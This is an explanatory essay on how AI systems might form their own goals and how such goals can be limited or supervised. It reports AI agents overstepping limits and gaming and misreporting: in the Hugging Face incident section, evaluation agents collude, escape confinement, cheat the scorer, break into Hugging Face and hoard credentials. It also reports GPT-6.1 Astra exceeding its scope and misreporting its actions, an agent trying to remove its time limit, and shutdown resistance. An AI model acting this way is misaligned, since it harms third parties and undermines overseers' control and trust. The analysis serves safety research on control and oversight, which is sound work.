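The book extends the conclusion to the will, saying that AI systems able to "will" a takeover of society are also impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2023) give the reason more directly in *Why machines do not understand*, arguing that a machine can emulate only what can be modelled mathematically and that the will can't be. They do not deny that people have wills, which they consider compatible with the laws of physics.

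In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) objects that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility without proving one. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. He showed that assuming such a program exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof about complex systems. They show at most that current methods fail, and they cite eminent physicists who doubted that better ones would come. Rapaport also questions why the emulation must be so accurate, since people get by with incomplete models of the world, and he quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we still don't understand feathers but can fly.

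Jonathan Simon (2023), in his *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, distinguishes copying a particular thing from producing another of the same type. Forecasters may never predict exactly where a given hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate a realistic hurricane. Similarly, an AI system would not have to match any particular person's brain to have human-level intelligence. Simon adds that some digital systems may have the features of complexity that Landgrebe and Smith list. For instance, a neural network's parameters evolve during training, and small differences can lead it to different solutions.

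Neither critic discusses the will itself, but their objections apply to it too. If having a will is a type of capacity, a machine might have one without reproducing any human's. Then even if nobody can model the human will, it would not follow that no machine can have a will.

The book's second edition (2025) keeps the same core argument. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) respond to the rapid rise in AI benchmark scores by arguing that prominent benchmarks are unreliable. They say test answers have leaked into training data, some tests are badly made and developers optimise for the scores. These are real problems, but leaked answers can't explain the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, because no answer existed to leak. Still, a proof in a precisely defined branch of mathematics doesn't refute their central claim, which concerns behaviour in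 open-ended, changing environments.

In the book, Landgrebe and Smith also argue that computers have no mental life, however well they perform. Following the philosopher John Searle, they say that observers attribute a mental life to what is only a physical process, much as people give a dollar bill its value by treating it as money. On this view, even a machine that set and pursued its own goals for years would not want anything.

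Rapaport thinks that some emulations are the real thing, particularly when they reproduce information processing. Simulating addition produces an actual sum, for example, while simulating a storm produces no rain. Whether a machine could have a will depends partly on whether a will is more like addition or more like a storm. *Machine wanting* (2013) treats it as more like a storm. It argues that wants are physical things or events, not propositions, so no chain of pure logic can end in one. This would rule out wanting in a machine that consisted only of logic, but every actual computer is also a physical object. The paper then considers what physical structure goal-directed systems share, which leaves open whether engineers could build it.

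A machine without a will could still act on goals that nobody gave it. A chess program can beat a person whether or not it wants to win, and an AI system that formed a harmful goal could do the same damage whether or not it wanted anything.

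## Why could goal formation be dangerous?

A system can do great harm while pursuing a goal that nobody objects to. In a thought experiment credited to Marvin Minsky, people ask a powerful machine to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. The machine works out that more computing power would help, so it takes over the Earth's resources and turns them into computers.

People gave the machine this goal, which is bounded because either a proof or a disproof would complete it. The plan makes some mathematical sense. If the hypothesis is false, at least one zero is in the wrong place, and a machine that calculated enough zeros would eventually find it. People have checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, so a search for one would need far more computers. The danger comes entirely from the subgoals, which the machine adopted because they served the goal, and nobody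 had told it to leave the rest of the planet alone.

### Subgoals that suit almost any goal

More computers would also help a machine to forecast the weather or design drugs. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that systems with very different final goals tend to arrive at the same subgoals. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed it into an argument about AI risk, which runs roughly as follows:

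1. The system chooses its actions by how well they serve its goal.
2. A few things, such as staying in operation, learning more and controlling resources, help with almost any goal.
3. The system can find workable ways to get them.
4. The benefits exceed the costs and risks, as the system counts them.
5. Nothing in the system's goal or principles rules these actions out.
6. So the system will pursue these things, whatever its goal is.

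(The list of useful things usually includes keeping the present goal, for the reason given in the finality argument.)

The parcel robot shows why staying in operation helps with so many goals. If someone switches it off at the start, it achieves only the goals that the starting state already meets, which are 2,048 of the 4,095 possible goals in its building. If it stays on, it can reach every state and so achieve any goal. Staying on is therefore necessary for about half of the goals and doesn't prevent the robot from achieving the others.

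But this count treats every set of states as equally likely to be somebody's goal, and users don't pick goals at random. It also leaves the robot's power switch out of the description of the building. If the switch is included, "the parcel is in C and the robot is off" is an ordinary goal, and a robot that kept itself on would fail to achieve it. The risk depends on the goals that users and training produce, which may not resemble a random sample.

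Large amounts of computing power or money help mainly with goals that are very hard, very large or impossible to complete. Delivering a parcel takes a gripper and a little electricity, and a thousand extra robots wouldn't help.

Current systems may not choose their actions in the way the argument assumes. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes an AI system's motivations as patterns that favour actions expected to lead to some result. That result can be as small as closing a bracket in code, and a system can have many such motivations without any coherent long-term goal. Most mathematicians would love to prove the Riemann hypothesis but wouldn't steal a computer to do it, and an AI system may likewise follow principles, such as honesty or keeping promises, that concern the action itself rather than its results.

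The premise that systems could find workable ways to gain resources is harder to dismiss. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to.

The premise about the drawbacks of seizing resources is easy to overlook. Doing so is difficult, and people would resist, so a machine that expected to prove the hypothesis within a week on its existing computers would have little reason to take the risk. Greater capability makes legitimate methods more effective, but it also makes seizing resources easier, and no general argument determines which effect is larger. Instrumental convergence therefore better predicts how a capable system with few principles would pursue a very hard goal than how AI systems in general will behave.

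### When a bounded goal has no stopping point

Even for a system like that, the argument seems to have a limit. Jemal Young, in *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a system has no incentive to keep pursuing a subgoal once it has achieved the goal behind it. Minsky's machine would stop building computers when it had its proof. It would already have harmed anyone living where it built them, but it would not expand endlessly. One reply to the post objects that this limit assumes the system can finish the goal for good and know for certain that it has.

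Suppose a solver thinks its answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, and each check halves that doubt. The table shows how many percentage points of confidence each check adds, and the net gain if each check carries a penalty equivalent to 0.2 points.

| Check | Doubt before | Doubt after | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
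| 3 | 0.25% | 0.125% | 0.125 | −0.075 |

If checks are free, the solver never stops, because each one gains something and the doubt never reaches zero. At a cost of 0.2 points it stops after two. In general, check number $k$ gains $1/2^k$ points, so at a cost of $c$ points the solver carries on only while

$$\frac{1}{2^k} > c.$$

Even a tiny penalty for each check would make the solver stop. If the penalty were a thousand times smaller, or 0.0002 points, the solver would stop after twelve checks. The endless solver might therefore seem like a curiosity that depends on a penalty of exactly zero.

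However, the solver's objective has to account for the resources that checks use. If the objective is only to be right, the solver has no reason to avoid a check that uses electricity a city needs. The number of checks is also a poor measure of the harm, since a solver that did only twelve might build a new data centre for each.

A bounded goal can also lack a stopping point because no state completes it. For example, a machine might try to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis, which might be true but impossible to prove from the axioms the machine uses. The machine could then search forever without detecting that the task is impossible. Goals that require keeping something true have a similar problem. A robot whose goal is to keep a parcel in room C is never finished, even after it has moved the parcel there.

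Young doubts that uncertainty about success will produce endless effort in practice. He says that current models are satisficers, Simon's term for agents that accept a good enough result, and that models trained to be helpful "stop just fine". A commenter replies that models stop mainly because they lose track during long tasks, so more capable models with the same values might not stop. Neither proposes an experiment to distinguish these explanations. Young recalls a study of shutdown resistance by the research group Palisade, in which models said they wanted to avoid shutdown so they could complete their task. That would make staying in operation a subgoal, as instrumental convergence predicts, rather than an open-ended goal.

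### Goals that nobody set

Minsky's machine keeps the goal that people gave it, but training might produce a goal that nobody set. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) considers how this could happen to Agent-3, an imaginary system in the AI 2027 scenario, where 200,000 copies of it do research for an AI company. The company writes a specification of how it wants the system to behave. Graders, most of them automated, score the system's work on a wide variety of tasks, and training reinforces whatever scored well. The system's goals could depart from what the developers intended at any of these stages.

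Sometimes the score itself rewards the wrong behavior. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Young considers rewards of this kind a realistic source of open-ended goals, because they keep accumulating and the agent loses nothing by taking longer.

A system can also learn the wrong goal when its training is scored correctly. Kokotajlo describes a small neural network that learned to find cheese in virtual mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When researchers later put it somewhere else, the network went past the cheese and headed for the corner. The training score couldn't distinguish "get the cheese" from "go to the corner, then get the cheese", because both had earned the same rewards. The outcome depended on which pattern was easier for the network to learn,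 and researchers can't yet predict that reliably. Kokotajlo suggests that a system trained on thousands of computer games might similarly acquire the goal of making scores go up, then neglect its work because somebody had added a score counter to its messaging software.

A system that understood its own training might aim for the reward itself. The argument is that a system with any other aim would sometimes get less reward, and training would then push it towards seeking reward directly. Kokotajlo replies that such conflicts may be too rare to matter, and that most people aren't obsessed with whatever reinforces their own behaviour, though drug addicts might be an exception. He also says it is unclear what a reward-seeking system would do when nobody was giving out rewards.

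Training might also turn subgoals into final goals. Knowledge and resources help with so many tasks that a system could come to value them for their own sake, as some people value money. This weakens Young's objection to instrumental convergence. A system has no reason to keep gathering resources for a proof it already has, but it would still have a reason to gather them if training had made it value resources for their own sake. However, goals like these are only a few of the many possible goals that would score well in training.

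Vague instructions create a different risk, because the system has to decide what they mean. Suppose Agent-3's specification requires it to act in the best interests of humanity, and Agent-3 concludes that humanity would be better off if AI progress slowed down. If it stopped work to complain, it would complete fewer tasks and its scores would fall. Training therefore favours an interpretation that lets it keep working. This is specification in Richardson's sense, except that training selects interpretations by how well they score rather than how well they fit the original end.

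Reflection could also lead a system away from its instructions. Some people study philosophy and then adopt a grand ideology, and an AI system that reasoned about morality might do the same. Kokotajlo mentions the more hopeful view that sufficiently intelligent minds converge on a true morality, in which case reflection would make systems safer. Goals might also come from stories. In one preliminary experiment, a model trained on documents about AI systems cheating for reward became more likely to cheat, so science fiction about hostile machines could conceivably influence how real AI systems behave.

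Kokotajlo and two of his AI 2027 co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated how likely these goals were to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. Their estimates can add up to more than 100% because several goals can be prominent at once.

| Source of the goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| The developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
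| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and useful subgoals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

These are rough guesses about an imaginary system. Three people who worked on the same scenario put the probability of reward-seeking anywhere from 5% to 50%, which shows how little theory there is to go on. They agreed more closely that Agent-3 would pursue different goals in different circumstances, each putting the probability at 80% or higher.

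The resulting goals might still be bounded. Young thinks it very unlikely that training on bounded tasks would produce an open-ended goal, which would have to persist after each task ended, work better than simpler habits and survive any penalty for wasted computation. One commenter disagrees, arguing that minds naturally extend their values to new situations. For example, somebody who discovered that they lived in a computer simulation would care whether anyone outside was about to turn it off, although nothing in their life had trained them to. This argument is persuasive about people but less clearly applies to AI systems. The maze network also carried its goal into new situations, but this only led it to a corner for no useful purpose.

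The same commenter suggests, more simply, that people will create systems with open-ended goals on purpose. Many users would like an AI system they could tell to go out and make the world better for them. Training on open-ended tasks is one of the mechanisms Young considers realistic, and it doesn't require anything to go wrong.

### Do long, hard problems bring wants with them?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that a system can hardly become good at long, difficult tasks without starting to behave as if it wants things. Projects that take months run into unforeseen obstacles, and a system has to keep returning to the same target after each one to finish. Soares says that if a system brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, it "wants" that outcome in a behaviourist sense, whatever is happening inside it. For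 example, people might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry to fill itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Soares adds, with even less argument by his own account, that a system doesn't necessarily want what people trained it to achieve. Evolution selected early humans for leaving descendants, but they wanted good food, warmth and admiring friends, and people eventually invented birth control. If an AI system became very good at overcoming obstacles while pursuing a target its developers hadn't intended, Soares says, developers who tried to shut it down would be another obstacle.

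Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that this argument relies on two meanings of "want". If a system wants something only in the sense that it pursues that thing skilfully when asked, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. The danger comes from wants that people can neither control nor test for, and success at long tasks doesn't show that a system has such wants. A chess program keeps working towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays, but it doesn't resist if somebody tips the board over.

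Soares could reply that most real projects have no clear boundary like the edge of a chessboard. A system that runs a laboratory has to deal with broken equipment, late deliveries and colleagues who change their minds, so it needs some skill at getting around people. That seems right, but a system with this skill wouldn't necessarily use it against its operators. A good human manager has the same skill and still usually accepts the board's decision to cancel a project.

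AlphaProof Nexus, one of the AI systems that solved open problems in 2026, kept returning to the same theorem when its lemmas failed. This is the kind of persistence Soares describes. But the published accounts of these successes don't describe any system trying to get more computers or to keep running after it had a proof. This is partial evidence for Christiano's view that a system can persist within a task without pursuing anything beyond it.

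The evidence is limited, though, because these systems had little opportunity to do anything else. DeepMind's software determined when each run ended, so a run's ending doesn't show what the system would have done if it had continued. Lean also removed most doubt about whether a proof was correct. Nobody was competing with the systems for resources or trying to interrupt them. For its own results, OpenAI has published only edited or summarised versions of its models' reasoning, which might leave out any unusual plans.

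In July 2026, OpenAI accidentally created a more demanding test by giving capable agents a task they couldn't complete, leaving them unsure how it would be scored, and failing to confine them properly.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got in any other way. However, ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved.

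*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a report on the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them made contact with one another. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face and broke in between 11 and 13 July. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved.

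Wijk and colleagues found that agents with impossible tasks shared the objective of getting a passing score anyway. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. It gave them the right flag, which was all that OpenAI's scorer checked. But the agents had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Many therefore spent days trying to make an answer look legitimate when it would already have passed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

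This is some evidence against Young's view that uncertainty about success doesn't keep current models going. The agents differ somewhat from the solver that can't stop checking, because many of them thought their answer would probably fail, while that solver is only 1% unsure. One agent that was over 90% confident behaved more like the solver whose checks have downsides. It decided against a further step because it estimated that the step would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%.

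To study motives, Wijk and colleagues had AI systems read the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. Most agents received several labels.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
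| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and roughly 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records. OpenAI emphasizes solutions more, saying that attempts to look them up online were a primary driver of the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the agents as pursuing "their goal of solving the evaluation tasks". A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the investigators, suggests that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete the task.

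If so, they resembled Minsky's machine, which kept its given goal and adopted harmful subgoals. But the instructions had ruled out every route except the specified flaw, so an agent that tried to pass without using that flaw was pursuing a high score, a proxy for its given goal, instead of the goal itself. Training may have encouraged this. OpenAI found that attempts at complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, and that the training reinforced them.

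Neither explanation covers everything the agents did. OpenAI reports that some stopped considering what would help with their own task and began collecting access, information and credentials for the group to use. Others deliberately risked their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn something. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents legitimately worked together. The same training might explain some of the helpfulness. The sacrifices may also have been smaller than they look, because some agents thought they had already spoiled their chances, including one that reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

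Collecting access and credentials for later use is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. But the assigned task was to break into software, which made these subgoals unusually easy to arrive at, so the incident doesn't show that an agent working on a theorem would adopt them. The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. OpenAI later tested for the tendency to compromise infrastructure and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt.

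Many agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One noted this, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some refused to take part, but of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined in. A search of about 1,300 records found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

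The numbers on motives are more precise than the evidence justifies. GPT-5.6 Sol did the labelling, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They had only six days at OpenAI and did not check the labels in detail. The agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help, and a model's written reasoning may not be what causes its behaviour.

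Researchers could get better evidence by telling such agents that their answers had passed and seeing whether they stopped. Agents that wanted only a passing score should have no reason to continue, while those that had adopted the group's projects might carry on. Wijk and colleagues couldn't try anything like this on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

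## How can self-set goals be limited or supervised?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had instructions that ruled out the attack, and many of them recognised this. Instructions are an even weaker control when a system sets part of its own goal, because nobody knows in advance what to forbid. Other controls govern such things as what the system believes about its goal, who approves the goal, and what the system can access while pursuing it.

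| Approach | What it can prevent | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about a person's goal | Overriding someone who objects | An unsure system does less useful work | The person has no settled goal, or the system is too confident |
| Human approval of proposed goals | Pursuing ends that nobody wants | Reviewers' time | There are too many proposals, or the options steer the reviewer |
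| Limits on time, resources and scope | Endless effort and effects outside the task | Some long or unusual projects become impossible | The system ignores the limit or finds a way round it |
| No goals of its own | Plans that serve the system's own ends | People must choose the questions and act on the answers | Somebody connects the answers to tools that act |

Developers can combine these approaches, and the weaknesses of each are a reason to do so.

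### Uncertainty about a person's goal

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a robot who share a goal that only the person knows. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) defines it with a set of possible goals $\Theta$ and a reward that depends on the true goal, $\theta$. Both players receive the same reward. The robot starts with a probability for each goal. On each turn, the person acts, the robot updates its probabilities based on her action, and then the robot acts.

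This uncertainty can give the robot a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the planned action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of

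$$0.6\times10+0.4\times(-20)=-2,$$

and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and she is a perfect judge, she allows the action when it is worth 10 and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth $0.6\times10=6$. The robot therefore leaves its off switch working even though it places no value on obedience. Her decision contains information that it lacks.

A person who errs three times in ten will block some good actions and allow some bad ones. Waiting is then worth

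$$0.6\times0.7\times10+0.4\times0.3\times(-20)=1.8,$$

which is still the best option. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ the value is $6-14\varepsilon$, so the robot would rather wait unless she errs more than three times in seven. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In that model, someone who errs 30% of the time about a gain of 10 errs only about 16% of the time about a loss of 20, which raises the value of waiting to about 3.

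However, the incentive depends on how unsure the robot is that the action is good. The next table compares the original robot with one that is 95% sure.

| Robot's choice | 60% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect judge | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wait for a judge who errs three times in ten | 1.8 | 6.35 |

A confident robot still lets a perfect judge decide, but it bypasses a fallible one. This is sometimes the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. But the same calculation would lead an overconfident system to override a competent adult. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then struggle to choose useful actions. This problem is worse when the robot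 has more actions to choose from, as in open-ended research.

The model also assumes that the robot can learn about the person's goal only from her decision. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn more about her goal from that source, and then decide whether to act.

Even a robot that is trying to help can leave the person with no way to correct it. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. Shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B allows it either at the side or on top. The person wants A, but suppose the robot gives A a probability of only 0.25. She places a block at the side. The robot assumes that she is simply building and isn't trying to signal anything, so it expects someone who wanted B to make this move half the time. The probability of A rises to

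$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.75\times0.5}=0.4.$$

When the person places the block at the side, the robot still thinks B is more likely and completes it. It would also have completed B if she had placed the block on top. The robot can correct this by assuming that she chooses her actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by placing the block on top, so a block at the side now suggests A.

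### When there is no settled goal to reveal

In all these examples the person already knows what she wants. The action is worth either +10 or −20 to her, and her decision reveals which. But someone who asks for "good mathematics" may not have decided whether she cares more about new theorems or about explanations of old ones. When the system shows her a research programme and she approves it, she may be forming a preference rather than revealing one. The robot then can't calculate the value of waiting, because her error rate is only defined if she already has a preference that her decision could fail to match.

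Even a longer list of possible goals may leave out the person's goal. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales assistance games to an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible goals, but the method still assumes that the person's goal is one of them.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces a single, fixed hidden goal with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during a conversation. In its example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to a vanilla cake for 12, and adds "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question. A language model proposes candidate goals, discards unlikely ones and ranks the rest. This is closer to how people decide what they want. But the reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied, so an assistant that took this literally could increase its reward by talking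 the shopper into goals that are easy to satisfy.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that methods which treat preferences as fixed can implicitly reward a system for changing them. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment that might avoid this, but each either allows influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious.

There are also mathematical limits on how well an assistant can serve a person whose preferences change. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who interact over many rounds. If the sequence of preference changes is fixed before the first round, their algorithms eventually earn at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They show that no efficient algorithm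 can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption about computation is false. They also prove that there are fundamental limits to what the assistant can learn when preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as when a mathematician's interests change after she reads the assistant's latest result.

A system that serves several people also has to combine goals that conflict. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) note in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that impossibility theorems about voting apply here, and that people may misrepresent what they want to influence the result. Mathematicians disagree about how much solutions matter compared with understanding, so a system that served the whole profession would face this problem even if each member had settled preferences.

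Deferring to a person still works well for rejecting bad plans. A mathematician who can't say which of two research programmes is better can immediately say that neither justifies taking over a city's power supply. So an AI system that defers to a person because it is uncertain about their goal is better at avoiding harmful subgoals than at choosing a worthwhile final goal.

### Letting people approve the goals

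In another approach, the system proposes several goals, with its reasons and an estimate of what each would take, and a person approves, changes or rejects them. The system works only on the approved goals and must ask again before changing one.

A person can help shape a goal without having settled on one beforehand. In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) use the term "target emergence" for tasks in which the standard for success becomes definite only as someone reacts to drafts and alternatives. They argue that such tasks may keep needing human participation however capable AI becomes, because the person's reactions help to create the standard. But they restrict this argument to targets grounded in a person's own judgements. It therefore doesn't rule out a system settling on a target alone, though that target might not be one a person had helped to form.

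The approach becomes harder to use as the number of proposals grows. The literature-search system FAR attempted 4,717 mathematical problems in one trial. A mathematician who spent ten minutes deciding whether each problem was worth attempting would need 786 hours, or about 20 working weeks. A filter that showed her only the best 100 would reduce this to 17 hours, but it would reject 98% of the problems before she saw them. Checking a random tenth wouldn't be much safer, because a single harmful proposal would go unchecked nine times in ten. *R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on AI safety, argues that manual oversight of any kind can't keep pace with increasingly capable systems.

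Reviewers can save time by approving broader goals. Approving "study the unit-distance problem" takes one decision but leaves nearly everything else to the system. People could keep almost all the control by approving every lemma, but AlphaProof Nexus could run for thousands of episodes on a single theorem, too many for anyone to review each step. Most practical schemes would have people approve the final goal and let the system choose its subgoals, although the harm in Minsky's thought experiment comes from the subgoals.

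Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues suggest in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025) that agents should check in before high-stakes decisions. They recognise that asking too rarely leads to serious mistakes and asking too often makes an assistant inconvenient. In one example, a lawyer tells an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback, and the assistant doesn't realise that only the in-house team should see it. A check-in rule might not help this lawyer, because an assistant that misses the confidentiality problem may also not realise that the stakes are high.

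The options a system offers can also steer the reviewer. Fourati and colleagues mention the compromise effect, in which adding an option makes an intermediate one more attractive. Suppose a system offers a one-week project costing \$500 and a one-month project costing \$5,000, and the reviewer leans towards the cheaper one. If the system adds a one-year project costing \$500,000, the one-month project becomes the moderate choice, and she may prefer it. This could happen even if everything the system told her was true and she approved the goal freely.

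It is hard to prevent a system's proposals from steering reviewers' preferences without losing the benefit of proposals, which is that seeing new options helps people work out what they want. When a reviewer changes her mind, she may have learned something or the system may have steered her. Developers could at least measure the effect by showing some reviewers a one-week project and a one-month project, showing others the same two plus a third, and comparing how often each group prefers the one-month project to the one-week project. They could also have reviewers write down their criteria before seeing any proposals, or take the proposals from several independent systems.

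### Limits on time, resources and scope

A limit can be an instruction to the system, such as "Spend no more than three days", or it can be enforced from outside. For example, DeepMind's software stopped AlphaProof Nexus after a set number of episodes, whether or not it had a proof. An enforced time limit stops a system that would otherwise keep checking its answer endlessly.

An enforced limit fails if the system can change the mechanism that enforces it. Gabriel and colleagues describe an AI research assistant that tried to rewrite the code to remove a strict time limit instead of finishing its work in time. An enforced limit can also be set wrongly, as happened with GPT-6 Astra's budget for Bloom's list of Erdős problems.

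OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra shows that stated limits can be unreliable. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short in staying within its scope and authorisation and in telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* adds that it did worse than its predecessor in both areas. It would proceed without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, so a user who relied on its reports might not discover that it had exceeded a limit.

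The same model was better at persisting with difficult tasks. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up when it meets an obstacle. A missing permission can look to a model like any other obstacle. This model's results show that a developer can improve a model's persistence while it gets worse at staying within scope, but they don't establish that this always happens.

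Misunderstanding doesn't explain all such failures. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute. In some tests, the instructions ruled out anything not listed. The model sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute cautions that OpenAI's usual safeguards were off and that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

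OpenAI's decision also supports testing, since the company found the problem before the public could use the model. But withholding a release doesn't control what a model does inside the company. Mint notes that many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. One agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. That limit failed even though it was enforced and not just stated, but engineers can look for gaps in a network more easily than they can predict when a model will disregard an instruction.

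Open-ended work makes it harder to decide what to limit. If OpenAI had told its model to use only geometry on the unit-distance problem, the model would have missed the disproof, which depended on number theory. Developers can avoid this by limiting a system's effects instead of its methods. For example, a solver can use any mathematics but have no internet access, a fixed amount of computing and no way to send messages. This suits pure mathematics better than biology, where somebody or something eventually has to carry out the experiments a system proposes.

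A series of bounded tasks can also add up to an unbounded one. If a system is allowed to suggest its next task each time it finishes one, and its notes carry over, it can pursue a single aim for years through three-day tasks. Each task would stay within its limit, so a supervisor who checked only those limits would miss the overall direction.

### Systems without goals of their own

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding the problem of controlling an AI system's goals by building one that has none. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. One generates theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If asked whether a drug will lower blood pressure, it would weigh the theories that fit the evidence and might answer "70%". It wouldn't order the drug, run a trial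 or choose its answer to influence the listener.

Such a system could also act as a guardrail for an agent. Before each action, the guardrail would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. People would still have to define serious harm and set the threshold, but they wouldn't have to review each action.

The main objection to Scientist AI is that open-ended research may need agency. Researchers decide which anomalies to follow up, return to a question after failed attempts and sometimes abandon it for a better one. A defender can reply that a system could recommend experiments without wanting to run them, by calculating how much each would reduce uncertainty. But almost any measurement reduces uncertainty about something, even a count of the pebbles in a garden, so someone still has to decide which uncertainties matter. Scientist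 AI leaves that decision to people, so it avoids self-set goals rather than making them safe.

It may be hard to keep the system limited to answering questions. A laboratory could write a short program that queries the system for the most informative experiment, has robots run it, adds the results to the data and repeats. The system itself would be unchanged, but the program, system and robots together would be an agent. Competing laboratories would have a reason to build this, because waiting for a person at every step is slow.

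### Supervising goals as they form

Sun and colleagues argue instead that designs such as Scientist AI struggle in open-ended environments, where new objectives and threats keep appearing, and that systems should form their own goals under continual supervision. They draw on a hypothesis that danger is greatest when a system combines intelligence, goals of its own and the ability to take consequential actions. Scientist AI removes the goals, and strict limits on tasks restrict the actions. Sun and colleagues would keep all three and try to make the goals safe.

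They hope that goals aligned with safety would guide a system consistently in situations that its designers hadn't foreseen, where a list of rules would run out. They also admit that such goals may drift or turn into the pursuit of a proxy. Their design, R²AI, has several parts that are meant to catch this:

1. A fast model filters inputs and outputs for known dangers.
2. A slower and more capable model reasons about unfamiliar or ambiguous cases.
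3. A simulated attacker searches for weaknesses in both models, and a verifier judges whether their responses were safe.
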